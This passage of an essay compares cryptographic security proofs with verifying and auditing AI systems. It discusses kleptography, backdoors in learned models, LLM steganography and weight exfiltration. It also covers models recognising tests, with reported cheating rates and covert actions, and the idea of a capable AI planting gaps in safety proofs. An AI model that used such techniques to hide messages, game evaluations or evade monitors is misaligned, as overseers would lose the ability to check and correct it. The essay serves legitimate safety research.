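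Developers had repaired the flaw by 2 June. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) explain in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that, because Orchard is private, cryptography alone cannot prove whether an attacker had already exploited the flaw. They think exploitation is unlikely, partly because many expert cryptographers had missed the flaw for four years. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the same failure had also led people to think the flaw did not exist.

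When Chaliasos and colleagues published their survey, nobody had publicly reported a malicious attack on a SNARK system. The first known case came in February 2026, when someone drained a small payment pool called Veil of about $5,000. As zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains, the attacker did not need any new mathematics. Veil used a proof system called Groth16, in which a proof consists of three values, A, B and C, and the verifier's check amounts to

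A × B = α × β + v × γ + C × δ

The setup procedure produces α, β, γ and δ in disguised form, and the verifier calculates v from the statement. The last step of the setup is supposed to make δ different from γ. Veil's developers skipped that step, so γ and δ were equal. An attacker could then set A = α, B = β and C = −v, and the equation would hold for any statement, true or false. A few days later, friendly hackers found the same mistake in a lottery called Foom and removed about $1.5 million before a thief could. zkSecurity, which audits such systems, says it has not yet seen a malicious theft of a million dollars.

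No prover in these cases defeated a complete soundness proof that the developers had applied correctly. The 2014 scheme had no proof, the Orchard circuit expressed the wrong statement, and Veil did not follow the setup the proof required. Treating the prover as the attacker solved the problem the mathematicians had set themselves, but it left plenty of room for ordinary mistakes.

### Proving which model ran

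The most direct use of these methods in AI is to check which model produced a reply, as the FlashProve tool does. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) aims to give clients this kind of check without a full SNARK, which they say adds at least a thousand times the original computation. They cite a system that takes about 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion parameters.

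Their faster protocol takes milliseconds. The server first commits to all the intermediate values in the model's calculation, so that it cannot change them later. The client then picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks each value on the path against the values that feed into it. Checking isolated values at random would work less well, because two models often differ noticeably only in the later layers.

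In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model, the check detected every substitution of a model that behaved very differently. Several natural ways of forging the intermediate values also failed. But Anchuri and colleagues only conjecture that forgery is hard in general, whereas Freivalds's guarantee is proven, so a more ingenious prover might find a forgery they did not try. Like FlashProve, even a perfect version of the check would establish only which model ran.

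### Debate and the hidden false step

Many questions about an AI system's work have no equation that a client could check. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, with a reward for the winner. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it concerns one small point that the judge can settle without following the whole argument.

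Irving and his colleagues pointed out that a judge with polynomial time can use debate to decide any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. This works because a PSPACE question can take the form of a game, in which an answer is right if its defender has a winning reply to everything the opponent might do. Soundness in an interactive proof holds against every prover, but in a debate it depends on an opponent that is able and willing to expose lies, so two debaters that cooperated could mislead the judge.

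In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Akbir Khan and colleagues later tested language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where the debaters could read a story that was hidden from the judges. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The results are encouraging, but neither experiment included a debater that could construct an argument too complicated for its opponent to untangle.

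Beth Barnes and Christiano described that danger in 2020 as the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks its claim into many smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, so that neither debater can work out which. Suppose debater A says a 2,048-bit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible smaller factors into a million ranges and says none of them contains a factor. Debater B knows A is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But to point to the false claim, B would have to factor the number. If B challenges a range at random, it has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right one. Otherwise, the judge sees B attack a true claim and lose.

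*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. B estimates the probability that each claim is true, instead of having to choose the false one, and A has to dispute one of these estimates. With q claims, B can give each a probability of 1 − 1/q, which allows for one false claim. A cannot tell which claim is false either, so it does not know where B's estimate is badly wrong. If A repeats the trick in the next round, B's estimate will be off by at most 1/q². The argument relies on the same idea as the ElGamal game, that a difference nobody can detect with the available computing power is of no use to an attacker.

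The theorem is that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent under stability assumptions, which roughly require that the answer not depend on very small errors in the probabilities. These assumptions exclude some true claims. If A's number is prime, B can still give each of the million claims a probability of 1 − 1/q, and A cannot show that this is wrong without searching the ranges. An honest A would need a more robust argument, which may not exist for some questions. The theorem concerns what a debater can achieve with the right strategy, and only experiments can show whether training would produce debaters that use it.

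### Models that prove their own answers

Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum stayed closer to the original theory in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier through an interactive proof. The verifier is sound regardless of how the model was trained or what it is trying to do, so it has at most a small chance of accepting a false answer. Training affects only how often the model proves its true answers.

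Their test case was the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 212 and 159, the model should answer 53 and also supply two multipliers that combine the numbers to give 53, such as 1 and −1, since 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation is right. The equation implies that any number dividing both 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so no common divisor can be larger. This verifier needs no random numbers and never accepts a wrong answer, even from a prover with unlimited computing power.

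A small language model with 6.3 million parameters learned to give the right answer almost every time, but it had more trouble proving its answers correct. After training on examples of successful proofs, it convinced the verifier in about 60% of cases. Further training with the verifier's decisions as the reward raised this to 78%, and examples that included the intermediate steps of the calculation raised it to 96%. Amit and her colleagues also proved that training on successful proofs works, though only under simplifying assumptions. Failures in the remaining 4% of cases make the model less useful but not less safe, since the verifier rejects any answer without a valid proof.

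A claim about a system's safety would need an exact definition, like the one for a greatest common divisor. If someone could write a fast program φ that decided whether a reply was acceptable, then deciding whether "for every prompt of up to a thousand tokens, the system's reply satisfies φ" is true would be a problem in PSPACE. By Shamir's theorem, people could check the claim with help from an untrusted prover, perhaps even the system itself. The general method would require the prover to add up results for around 10^5000 prompts, which no physical machine can do, so the prover would need a shortcut based on how the system works. Nobody yet knows how to write φ, and that has to be done before anyone can look for the shortcut.

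## Cryptographic algorithms that work against their users

An interactive proof protects a verifier from any prover, but only if the verifier's own software can be trusted. Since the 1980s cryptographers have also studied subverted algorithms, which someone has secretly altered to serve an attacker. These appear to work normally, so users who test them find nothing wrong and keep relying on them. This is the part of cryptography closest to the case of an AI system that works against the people who trust it.

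Most flaws in the record were honest mistakes, which an attacker would have had to find. A saboteur creates the gap and already knows how to use it, so all three factors in the earlier equation for P(failure) are close to 1.

### Hidden messages from missile silos

In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the missiles would have stood in some of 1,000 silos, and the Soviets would have received digitally signed reports that the Americans could not forge. In a more detailed retelling by ScienceBlogs (2018), trucks would keep moving missiles and dummy loads between the silos. A sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile" through a cryptographic module built by the Soviets, and more than 100 "missile" replies would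 mean that the Americans had broken the treaty.

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that the module could hide extra information in its replies, such as the location of the silo. The US National Security Agency thought the trick would work in theory but be easy to prevent. By Simmons's account, the Americans dropped the plan because of its cost. A ScienceBlogs writer could not work out how the original trick operated, and one of his readers doubts that the missiles were Minutemen.

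The host country decrypts every message before passing it on, to check that it contains only the agreed report. In an example from *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), each report has two possible ciphertexts that decrypt to the same text. The sender uses one to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host decrypts whichever one it receives, finds the report it expected, and forwards the hidden bit. Ten such bits can identify one silo among 1,000. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

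Many ordinary digital signatures can carry hidden messages because the signer must pick a fresh random number each time. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, describes how a signer can keep trying random numbers until ten bits of the signature match the hidden message. This takes about a thousand tries and produces a valid signature. Someone who sees only the signature cannot tell whether the signer used the first random number or the thousandth.

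In *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt responded with an authentication system that provably leaves no room for a hidden message. The proof covers only the content of the messages, so a device could still signal through their timing.

### Kleptography

In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung turned the idea against the device's owner. They described a sealed encryption product that encrypts its user's secret key with the manufacturer's public key, then leaks the result through its normal output. An engineer who takes the product apart finds only the public key, which cannot decrypt the leaked secrets. Young and Yung worked out versions for RSA, ElGamal and other systems, and called this kind of attack kleptography. Some cryptographers thought it far-fetched until 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden drew attention to a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

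The generator keeps a secret number, its state, and uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. In each round it multiplies Q by the state to produce an output, and multiplies P by the state to produce the next state. Anyone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can multiply an output by d to get the next state, and from that compute every later output.

The same thing happens in the toy group of powers of 2 modulo 23, where raising to a power replaces multiplying a point. Let Q be 2 and d be 3, so that P is 8. If the state is 4, the output is 2^4 = 16 and the next state is 8^4, which is 2 modulo 23. An eavesdropper who sees 16 and knows d calculates 16^3, which is also 2 modulo 23. Without d, the eavesdropper would have to find the state from the output, which is infeasible on a real curve. The real generator also discards 16 bits of each output, but the eavesdropper can try all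 65,536 possibilities.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG became a standard

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, trace the path of the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG through three standards bodies. In 2003 the United States objected to an entire draft ISO standard on random numbers and supplied a 153-page replacement that included the generator, with the same points P and Q that NIST later adopted. ISO published a standard containing the generator in 2005. Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, recalls that NIST and NSA staff did most of the work on the American standards, and that academics could hardly comment because the early documents were not public.

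Several people noticed the problem early. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on the project, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected generating Q more openly and had forbidden him to discuss that publicly. By January 2005 two cryptographers at Certicom had discovered the back door, and they tried to patent both its use and ways of avoiding it. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* concludes from the patent files that the NSA knew of the back door by 2005.

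In early 2006 other researchers showed that the generator's outputs were measurably biased. NIST standardised the generator in June anyway. In an appendix, NIST explained how users could generate their own P and Q but advised against it, and anyone who used their own values could not get their product certified. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door. NIST replied to one critic that it had no evidence anyone had the secret number.

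In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then "strongly" advised against using the generator, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013), but by then it was in dozens of commercial products. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used software library. A retired NSA official has said that the agency only wanted the generator for its own use and was happy for others to pick different points. The certification rule makes that hard to believe, but nobody has published d, so there is no mathematical proof of intent.

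The back door would have worked in practice. A team that included Bernstein and colleagues replaced P and Q in several products with points for which it knew d. Using 16 processors, the team then recovered the generator's state from encrypted web connections. This took from about two seconds for one RSA Security library to three hours for the hardest case with Microsoft's software.

Dual_EC_DRBG also had a conditional security proof. Daniel Brown, one of the two Certicom cryptographers, proved in 2006 that its output was secure if certain problems were hard and Q was a random point. He remarked that someone who knew d could recover the generator's state. The gap was therefore the assumption that a government agency had chosen Q at random, which mathematical checking could not settle. A reader of the proof could see the need to ask how Q had been chosen, as Kelsey did.

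### What testing cannot detect

A saboteur that can replace the encryption software doesn't need to influence a standard. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) studies this attack on encryption with a shared secret key. The altered program contains a second key known only to the saboteur. Its ciphertexts must decrypt normally, and users who test the program must be unable to tell it from the real one, even though they know their own keys.

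Most encryption programs mix fresh random bits into each message so that repeated messages look different. The altered program encrypts the message and applies a function, controlled by the saboteur's key, that turns the ciphertext into a 0 or a 1. If the result does not match the next bit of the user's key, the program draws new random bits and tries again. On average it needs two tries. After 128 messages, the saboteur can read the user's complete 128-bit key from the intercepted ciphertexts.

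By the theorem, this attack works against a broad class of schemes that use randomness and keep no record from one message to the next. Seven random bits per message are enough. Each test raises the users' chance of detecting the attack by at most about 2^−128, plus whatever they gain by breaking the saboteur's keyed function. *Mass-surveillance without the State* (Bellare, Jaeger and Kane, 2015) extended the attack to every randomised scheme.

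Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway also prove that a scheme can resist sabotage if, for any key, message and stage of the conversation, only one ciphertext decrypts to that message. A sabotaged program whose output must decrypt correctly then has to send the same ciphertext as the honest program, so the saboteur learns nothing extra, whatever their computing power. A counter can replace the random bits, so that repeated messages still look different when encrypted. Removing randomness may not be enough on its own, because the receiver's software might accept other ciphertexts that the honest program never produces.

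Bellare and colleagues point out that, despite this guarantee, an altered program could leak a key through small delays or through other parts of a protocol. Their theorem also assumes that ciphertexts from the altered program always decrypt. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering show in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* (2015) that weakening this assumption slightly removes the protection. The saboteur can arrange for the user to encrypt a secret trigger message that makes the program output the key, while the program behaves perfectly on every other message. Testers would almost never hit the trigger by chance.

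Armour and Poettering, in *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, attack the receiver's program instead, altering it to leak the key by accepting certain ciphertexts it should reject. As recently as 2025, Colombo and Vizár noted in *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration* that no earlier result covered a saboteur who alters the program and also steals the key directly. The 2014 theorem remains true in each of these papers, but the saboteur does something its definitions left out.

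### Watchdogs and separate parts

Randomness is too useful to abandon everywhere, so Alexander Russell, Qiang Tang, Moti Yung and Hong-Sheng Zhou looked for a way to keep it. In their watchdog model, introduced in 2016, the saboteur supplies every cryptographic program. A watchdog tests the programs against their public specification by running them on inputs it chooses, then accepts or rejects them. If the watchdog accepts the programs, they must be secure in use.

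Testing a randomised encryption program as a single unit fails because the program controls the random bits, has the key and can examine the ciphertext before sending it. The watchdog model allows designers to split the program. One part generates random bits without access to the key. Another part computes the ciphertext from the key, the message and the random bits. The generator can no longer choose bits to suit the key, and the encryption part can no longer reject a ciphertext and draw new bits. Because the encryption part has only one correct output for each input, the watchdog can check its output against the specification.

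The generator may still produce bits that the saboteur can predict, as Dual_EC_DRBG would. Designers can run two generators that cannot communicate and hash their outputs together, so that neither controls the result. A saboteur can also build in a secret trigger, and a part that misbehaves on one input in 2^128 will pass any test. Users can combine each message with a random string before encrypting it, and send the string with the ciphertext. The encryption part then receives only random-looking inputs, so a saboteur can no longer steer it to the trigger.

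*Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary*, by Russell, Tang and colleagues, presents encryption that remains semantically secure even when a saboteur can tamper with all the relevant algorithms. According to the paper, earlier results needed some trusted component or a restriction on the saboteur. Someone must still make sure that the parts are separate and join them correctly, but this is a much smaller job than inspecting all the code.

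Engineers can only partly split an AI system in the same way. They can separate the neural network, which calculates the probability of each possible next word, from the random-number generator that helps to choose one. But no layer inside the network has a specification that a watchdog could test it against. Users also cannot disguise a question with random bits, because the model has to interpret it.

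### The defender's game for learned models

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a model a hidden backdoor that no efficient test of its behaviour will reveal.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu asked when a defender can still win. In their game, the attacker first chooses a function f and a distribution of ordinary inputs. One input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker produces a second function, f*, that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a tiny share of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with its trigger, and has to say which. It can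 examine the function in full and does not have to search for the trigger, since it sees each input as the function is about to process it.

If a computer can efficiently learn functions of this kind from examples, the defender can use the function it received to label random inputs, train a new function on those examples, and compare the two functions' answers to the suspicious input. Suppose the defender uses 1,000 examples and f* differs from f on one input in a million. The chance that the backdoor affects any of the examples is at most 0.1%, so the new function is almost certainly trained only on f's answers. If it agrees with f on 99% of random inputs, it will also agree with f on the trigger about 99% of the time, and its disagreement with f* will expose the backdoor.

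A defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about an input, leading to an endpoint that gives the answer. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, where each question tests a new bit of the input, fewer than 0.05% of random inputs need more than 20 questions. To change the answer to a typical trigger while affecting at most one input in 2^41, the attacker must build a new tree that needs more than 20 questions for that trigger. The defender only has to count the questions, whereas nobody knows an efficient way to learn every such tree from random examples.

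Christiano and his colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for programs in general if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This kind of obfuscation scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. Cryptographers have good theoretical reasons to think it is possible. Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, so the result could apply to some of them, but it does not show that ordinary training produces scrambled programs.

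The positive results depend on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could pick an input on which even an honest function's answer was hard to predict, and the defender could not use its newly trained function to check the answer.

### Fewer choices in AI outputs

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Someone who tampers with this software can use the choice of tokens to hide data in the reply. At an average of one bit per token, a 1,000-token reply can hide seven 128-bit keys.

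Researchers began to close this channel in 2025. One obstacle was that a model may answer the same prompt differently even with the random choices switched off, because servers process requests in groups, and the grouping causes small rounding differences that build up. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. After they rewrote the calculations so that grouping didn't affect the results, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, this change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

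Roy Rinberg and colleagues applied the idea to theft in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). They consider an attacker who controls a server and hides pieces of the model's weights in ordinary replies. A trusted verifier repeats the calculation with the same random numbers and looks for tokens that normal rounding differences cannot explain. For a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the information an attacker could hide by more than 99.5%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Tools from 2026 that prove which model ran, such as FlashProve, could remove the same freedom, but only if the statement they prove also fixes the random numbers.

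Checking the software in this way does not limit the model's own choices. If the weights lead a model to signal through its choice of synonyms, an exact rerun will produce the same signal and the reply will pass. A formal proof of the answer can also leave room for signals. In the earlier example of a greatest common divisor, the model proved that 53 was right for 212 and 159 with the multipliers 1 and −1. Infinitely many other pairs also work, such as 4 and −5, since 4 × 212 − 5 × 159 = 53. A verifier that accepts them all is sound, but the model can hide a message in its choice of pair. Requiring the pair with the smallest first multiplier above zero would close this channel.

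Essays and computer programs have no single correct form, so the usual way to remove hidden messages is to have a trusted model rewrite the text. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt tested this in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) and found that, under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited the best codes they had built to about three bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 128-bit key needs about 43 kilobytes. Artur Zolkowski and colleagues, in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), found that the models of the time could not hide short messages from a monitor under normal conditions, but could with a private scratchpad and a code agreed in advance. Models have improved a great deal since then, so their failure under normal conditions is already weak evidence about current models.

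### Sabotage without a saboteur

The attacks in this literature need someone to choose a secret key or trigger in advance and hide it from the testers. A model that became misaligned in training has no such planner, because the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve a score. No outsider has to receive a signal, either. Whether training would produce a hostile model at all is a separate question.

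The proofs that sabotage is undetectable no longer apply after this change, because they depend on the testers lacking the saboteur's key. In a trained model, whatever determines when it misbehaves must be in the weights or in what the model reads, and the developers have the weights. It may still be very hard to find, but no theorem shows that it is as hard to find as a cryptographic key. Citing these impossibility results against all testing of AI systems assumes a more careful opponent than training alone is likely to produce.

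The defender's game is also less reassuring because the triggers that training produces are not random. A model might misbehave only when it has unsupervised access to a large sum of money. A function trained on ordinary inputs might predict very little about that situation, so comparing its answers with the model's could miss the misbehavior or raise constant false alarms.

Random testing can miss rare failures whether or not anyone planned them. A model that misbehaves on one input in a billion has a 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests. The remedy of removing free choices also applies whether or not the program was altered deliberately, because the proof about unique ciphertexts does not depend on who altered it or why. If only one output is acceptable and someone checks for it, the output cannot carry a hidden message, although its timing still can.

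A capable AI system could also become the planner. If it writes security software, helps to train its successor or drafts the specification for its own safety proof, it can choose a secret key as a human saboteur would, and the results about such saboteurs apply in full. If such a system helps prepare a proof, the share of honest mistakes in the record is a poor estimate of P(G), because a hostile system could put a gap in the proof on purpose. Human review would not necessarily stop it. NIST made Dual_EC_DRBG a standard even though at least four people outside the NSA had already asked about or discovered its weakness.

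## Checking a model whose weights are already fixed

Auditors choose their tests after training has fixed an AI model's weights, and they can read the weights, copy them and run the model again. Anything training left in the model is already there, just as a saboteur's changes to an encryption program must be finished before anyone tests it. Cryptographers, by contrast, publish a scheme first, and attackers then have years to design an attack that fits it. This difference in order is the best technical reason to think that the risk from an AI system is lower than the record of failed cryptographic proofs suggests.

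### Who moves last

The advantage of moving last comes down to the order of two phrases, "for every" and "there is", which logicians call quantifiers. Compare these claims:

- For every unsafe model, there is a test that exposes it.
- There is a test that exposes every unsafe model.

Suppose a model can receive 1,000 possible questions, and an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to exactly one of them. A test containing only the right question can expose any particular unsafe model. But a test that exposes every unsafe model must include all 1,000 questions, because if it omits one, it misses the model that is harmful only on that question.

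A cryptographic scheme has to withstand every adversary, but an auditor who chooses tests after training only has to expose one model, whose weights are already fixed. Freivalds's check for matrix multiplication also depends on choosing the test last, so the prover must submit its answer before the verifier picks the random column vector.

However, the auditor still has to find the question that exposes the unsafe model. Ten questions picked at random after training will do so only 1% of the time. That is still better than announcing ten questions in advance, because a model built to deceive would always pass them. If the auditor could identify the harmful question from the weights, the check would expose the unsafe model every time.

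The argument that fixed weights make AI easier to check than cryptography therefore has four premises:

1. The model cannot adapt to the check.
2. The tests resemble the situations the model will meet in use.
3. Auditors can question copies of the model separately.
4. Auditors can learn from the weights what the model would do.

### Checks that become part of training

A test devised after a model's weights are fixed can't affect those weights. But developers who find a fault usually retrain the model, and the test it failed then influences the next version.

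An unsafe model can pass a safety test through repeated attempts, even if nobody trains on the test itself. Suppose a test misses 5% of unsafe models, and a developer whose training method always produces unsafe models keeps training new ones until one passes. If the results are independent, the chance that one passes within 20 attempts is 64%. Auditors can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and counting the failures before a pass.

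Training directly against bad behaviour can also make a model's test results harder to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, trained two models to follow written rules against covert actions such as lying or secretly breaking instructions. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the other, in tests well outside the training examples. The training also made the models reason more explicitly about being in a test. When the researchers removed those thoughts from a model's reasoning, covert actions increased, and when they added such thoughts, covert actions decreased. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

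Some systems also keep learning after the audit. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objects that experiments on such a system go out of date as soon as it does anything, even reading a newspaper. Nora Belrose replied that researchers can include the learning in their experiments by letting the system learn in different environments and observing the results. That is reasonable advice, but auditors still lose part of the advantage of checking fixed weights, because the system will learn from new experiences after the tests.

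### Three thousand tests without a failure

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)^n

A model that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure. An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That rate may be too high, since a service with a million requests a day could have 1,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests with no failures.

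The calculation holds for any fixed model, however clever or hostile, if the tests are a random sample of the inputs it will receive in use. The model cannot treat such tests differently, because nothing distinguishes them from real requests. But auditors cannot sample future requests, and it would be dangerous to give a model control of a real power station to test whether it would sabotage it. They have to build imitations instead, and a model may notice the difference.

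Suppose a model misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real, and it correctly classifies 99% of tests as tests. Only 30 of the 3,000 tests then provide evidence about how often it misbehaves in situations it classifies as real, and the upper limit on that rate rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. If it classifies every test correctly, the tests set no upper limit on that rate, however many it passes.

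### How well models recognise tests

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model did best.

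These scores fall well short of perfect recognition, and the style of the model that produced a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, which shows what they can recognise when prompted but not how often they consider the matter on their own. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning can miss cases where it recognises one without saying so. By that count, awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

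*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that recognising a test has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. This does not always make models look safer.

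In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published a comparison of how six models respond to warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain part of this gap. Models respected the warning 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should, but only 23% of the time when they took it for a malicious instruction planted to see if they would obey.

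The tests corresponded only roughly to real cases, and six models are a small sample. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they misstated how often the models misbehaved.

An experiment from the same month found the effect people usually fear, that a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in a test environment with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without that line and 53% with it. The comparison used one environment and a couple of days'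 work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Awareness of a test can make a model behave better or worse, so auditors cannot apply a standard correction to their results. They would have to measure the effect for each model and each kind of test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for not doing this fully. The company examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But it said little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

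Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. The premise that tests resemble real use is therefore already doubtful, and newer models tend to be better at telling the two apart.

### Questioning copies separately

Police question suspects in separate rooms so that they can't adjust their stories to match. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson brought this idea into cryptography in 1988 by introducing interactive proofs with several provers. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions begin.

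Two provers claim to have coloured a map of four countries, all bordering one another, with three colours so that no neighbours share a colour. This is impossible. To test the claim, the verifier picks a country at random for each prover and asks for its colour. The answers must match if the two countries are the same and differ if they are not. A single prover who heard both questions could pass every time by making up colours on the spot, but two isolated provers have to settle on a colour for each country in advance. Whatever they choose, at least two of the sixteen possible pairs of questions will expose them, so the verifier catches them at least one time in eight. After forty rounds with fresh random questions, their chance of escaping detection is below 0.5%.

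Isolation commits the provers to a complete table of answers, even if the table is far too large to write down. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund used this in 1990 to prove that MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of problems that a verifier can check in polynomial time with several isolated provers. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, such as colouring a map of 2^1000 countries when a short program computes which ones share a border. With one prover, the corresponding class is PSPACE, which most researchers believe is much smaller. On a map this large, the simple check would almost never reach the faulty border. The proof solves this by having the provers encode their colours in polynomials, so that a single fault affects a large share of the possible questions.

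Copies of an AI model fit this theory well. If auditors start each copy afresh, switch off its random choices and prevent the rounding differences described earlier, the same question always gets the same answer. The model then acts as a fixed table of answers, which is what isolation is meant to enforce. One copy is enough if the auditors reset it between questions.

The theory also covers identical copies that tell identical lies, since it allows the provers to agree on their lies beforehand. In the map example, the provers do best by giving identical answers, and the verifier catches them because some pair of neighbours has the same colour. But this check depends on the rule that neighbours must have different colours. If every copy of a model says that it would never disable its monitoring, there may be no second question whose answer must conflict with the first if the claim is false.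 In that case, auditors would learn very little from the copies' agreement.

Isolation also has to hold in practice. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were meant to be isolated too.

### Rewinding

Auditors can also reset a copy of the model to an earlier point and ask it a different question. Cryptographers have long done this in their proofs to show that a prover knows a secret.

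In a protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1989, the prover shows that it knows the secret exponent behind a public key without revealing it. In the toy group of powers of 2 modulo 23, the public key is 18 and the secret x is 6. The prover picks a random number k, say 3, and sends 2^3 = 8. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, and the prover answers with k + cx modulo 11. The verifier checks the answer by raising 2 to that power and comparing the result with 8 × 18^c. If c is 1, the answer is 9, and both 2^9 and 8 × 18 equal 6 modulo 23.

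If we rewind the prover to just after it sent 8 and give it the challenge 2 instead, it answers 15, which is 4 modulo 11. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives 4 − 9 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, the secret exponent x. A prover that can answer both challenges could therefore have worked out x.

A knowledge extractor is the procedure that rewinds the prover and calculates the secret. In an ordinary run, the prover answers only one challenge for each k, so the secret stays safe. The extractor exists only in the proof, because nobody can rewind a person.

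Auditors can rewind an AI model. For example, they can save an agent's state just before it decides whether to make a payment, then rerun the decision a thousand times with different amounts or apparent levels of supervision. In the comments on Byrnes's article, Belrose lists similar powers, such as stopping a model's reasoning early or rolling it back to a previous state, and finds it baffling that anyone would think they hardly matter.

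Rewinding helps an audit, but less than it helps in Schnorr's protocol, where the secret can be computed from two correct answers to different challenges. If an agent behaves differently when supervision appears to be off, the auditors learn that supervision affects it, but not why, or what else would. They also can't reverse the agent's effects on the world. Once the agent has made a real payment, further runs have to use a simulated bank, and the agent may notice.

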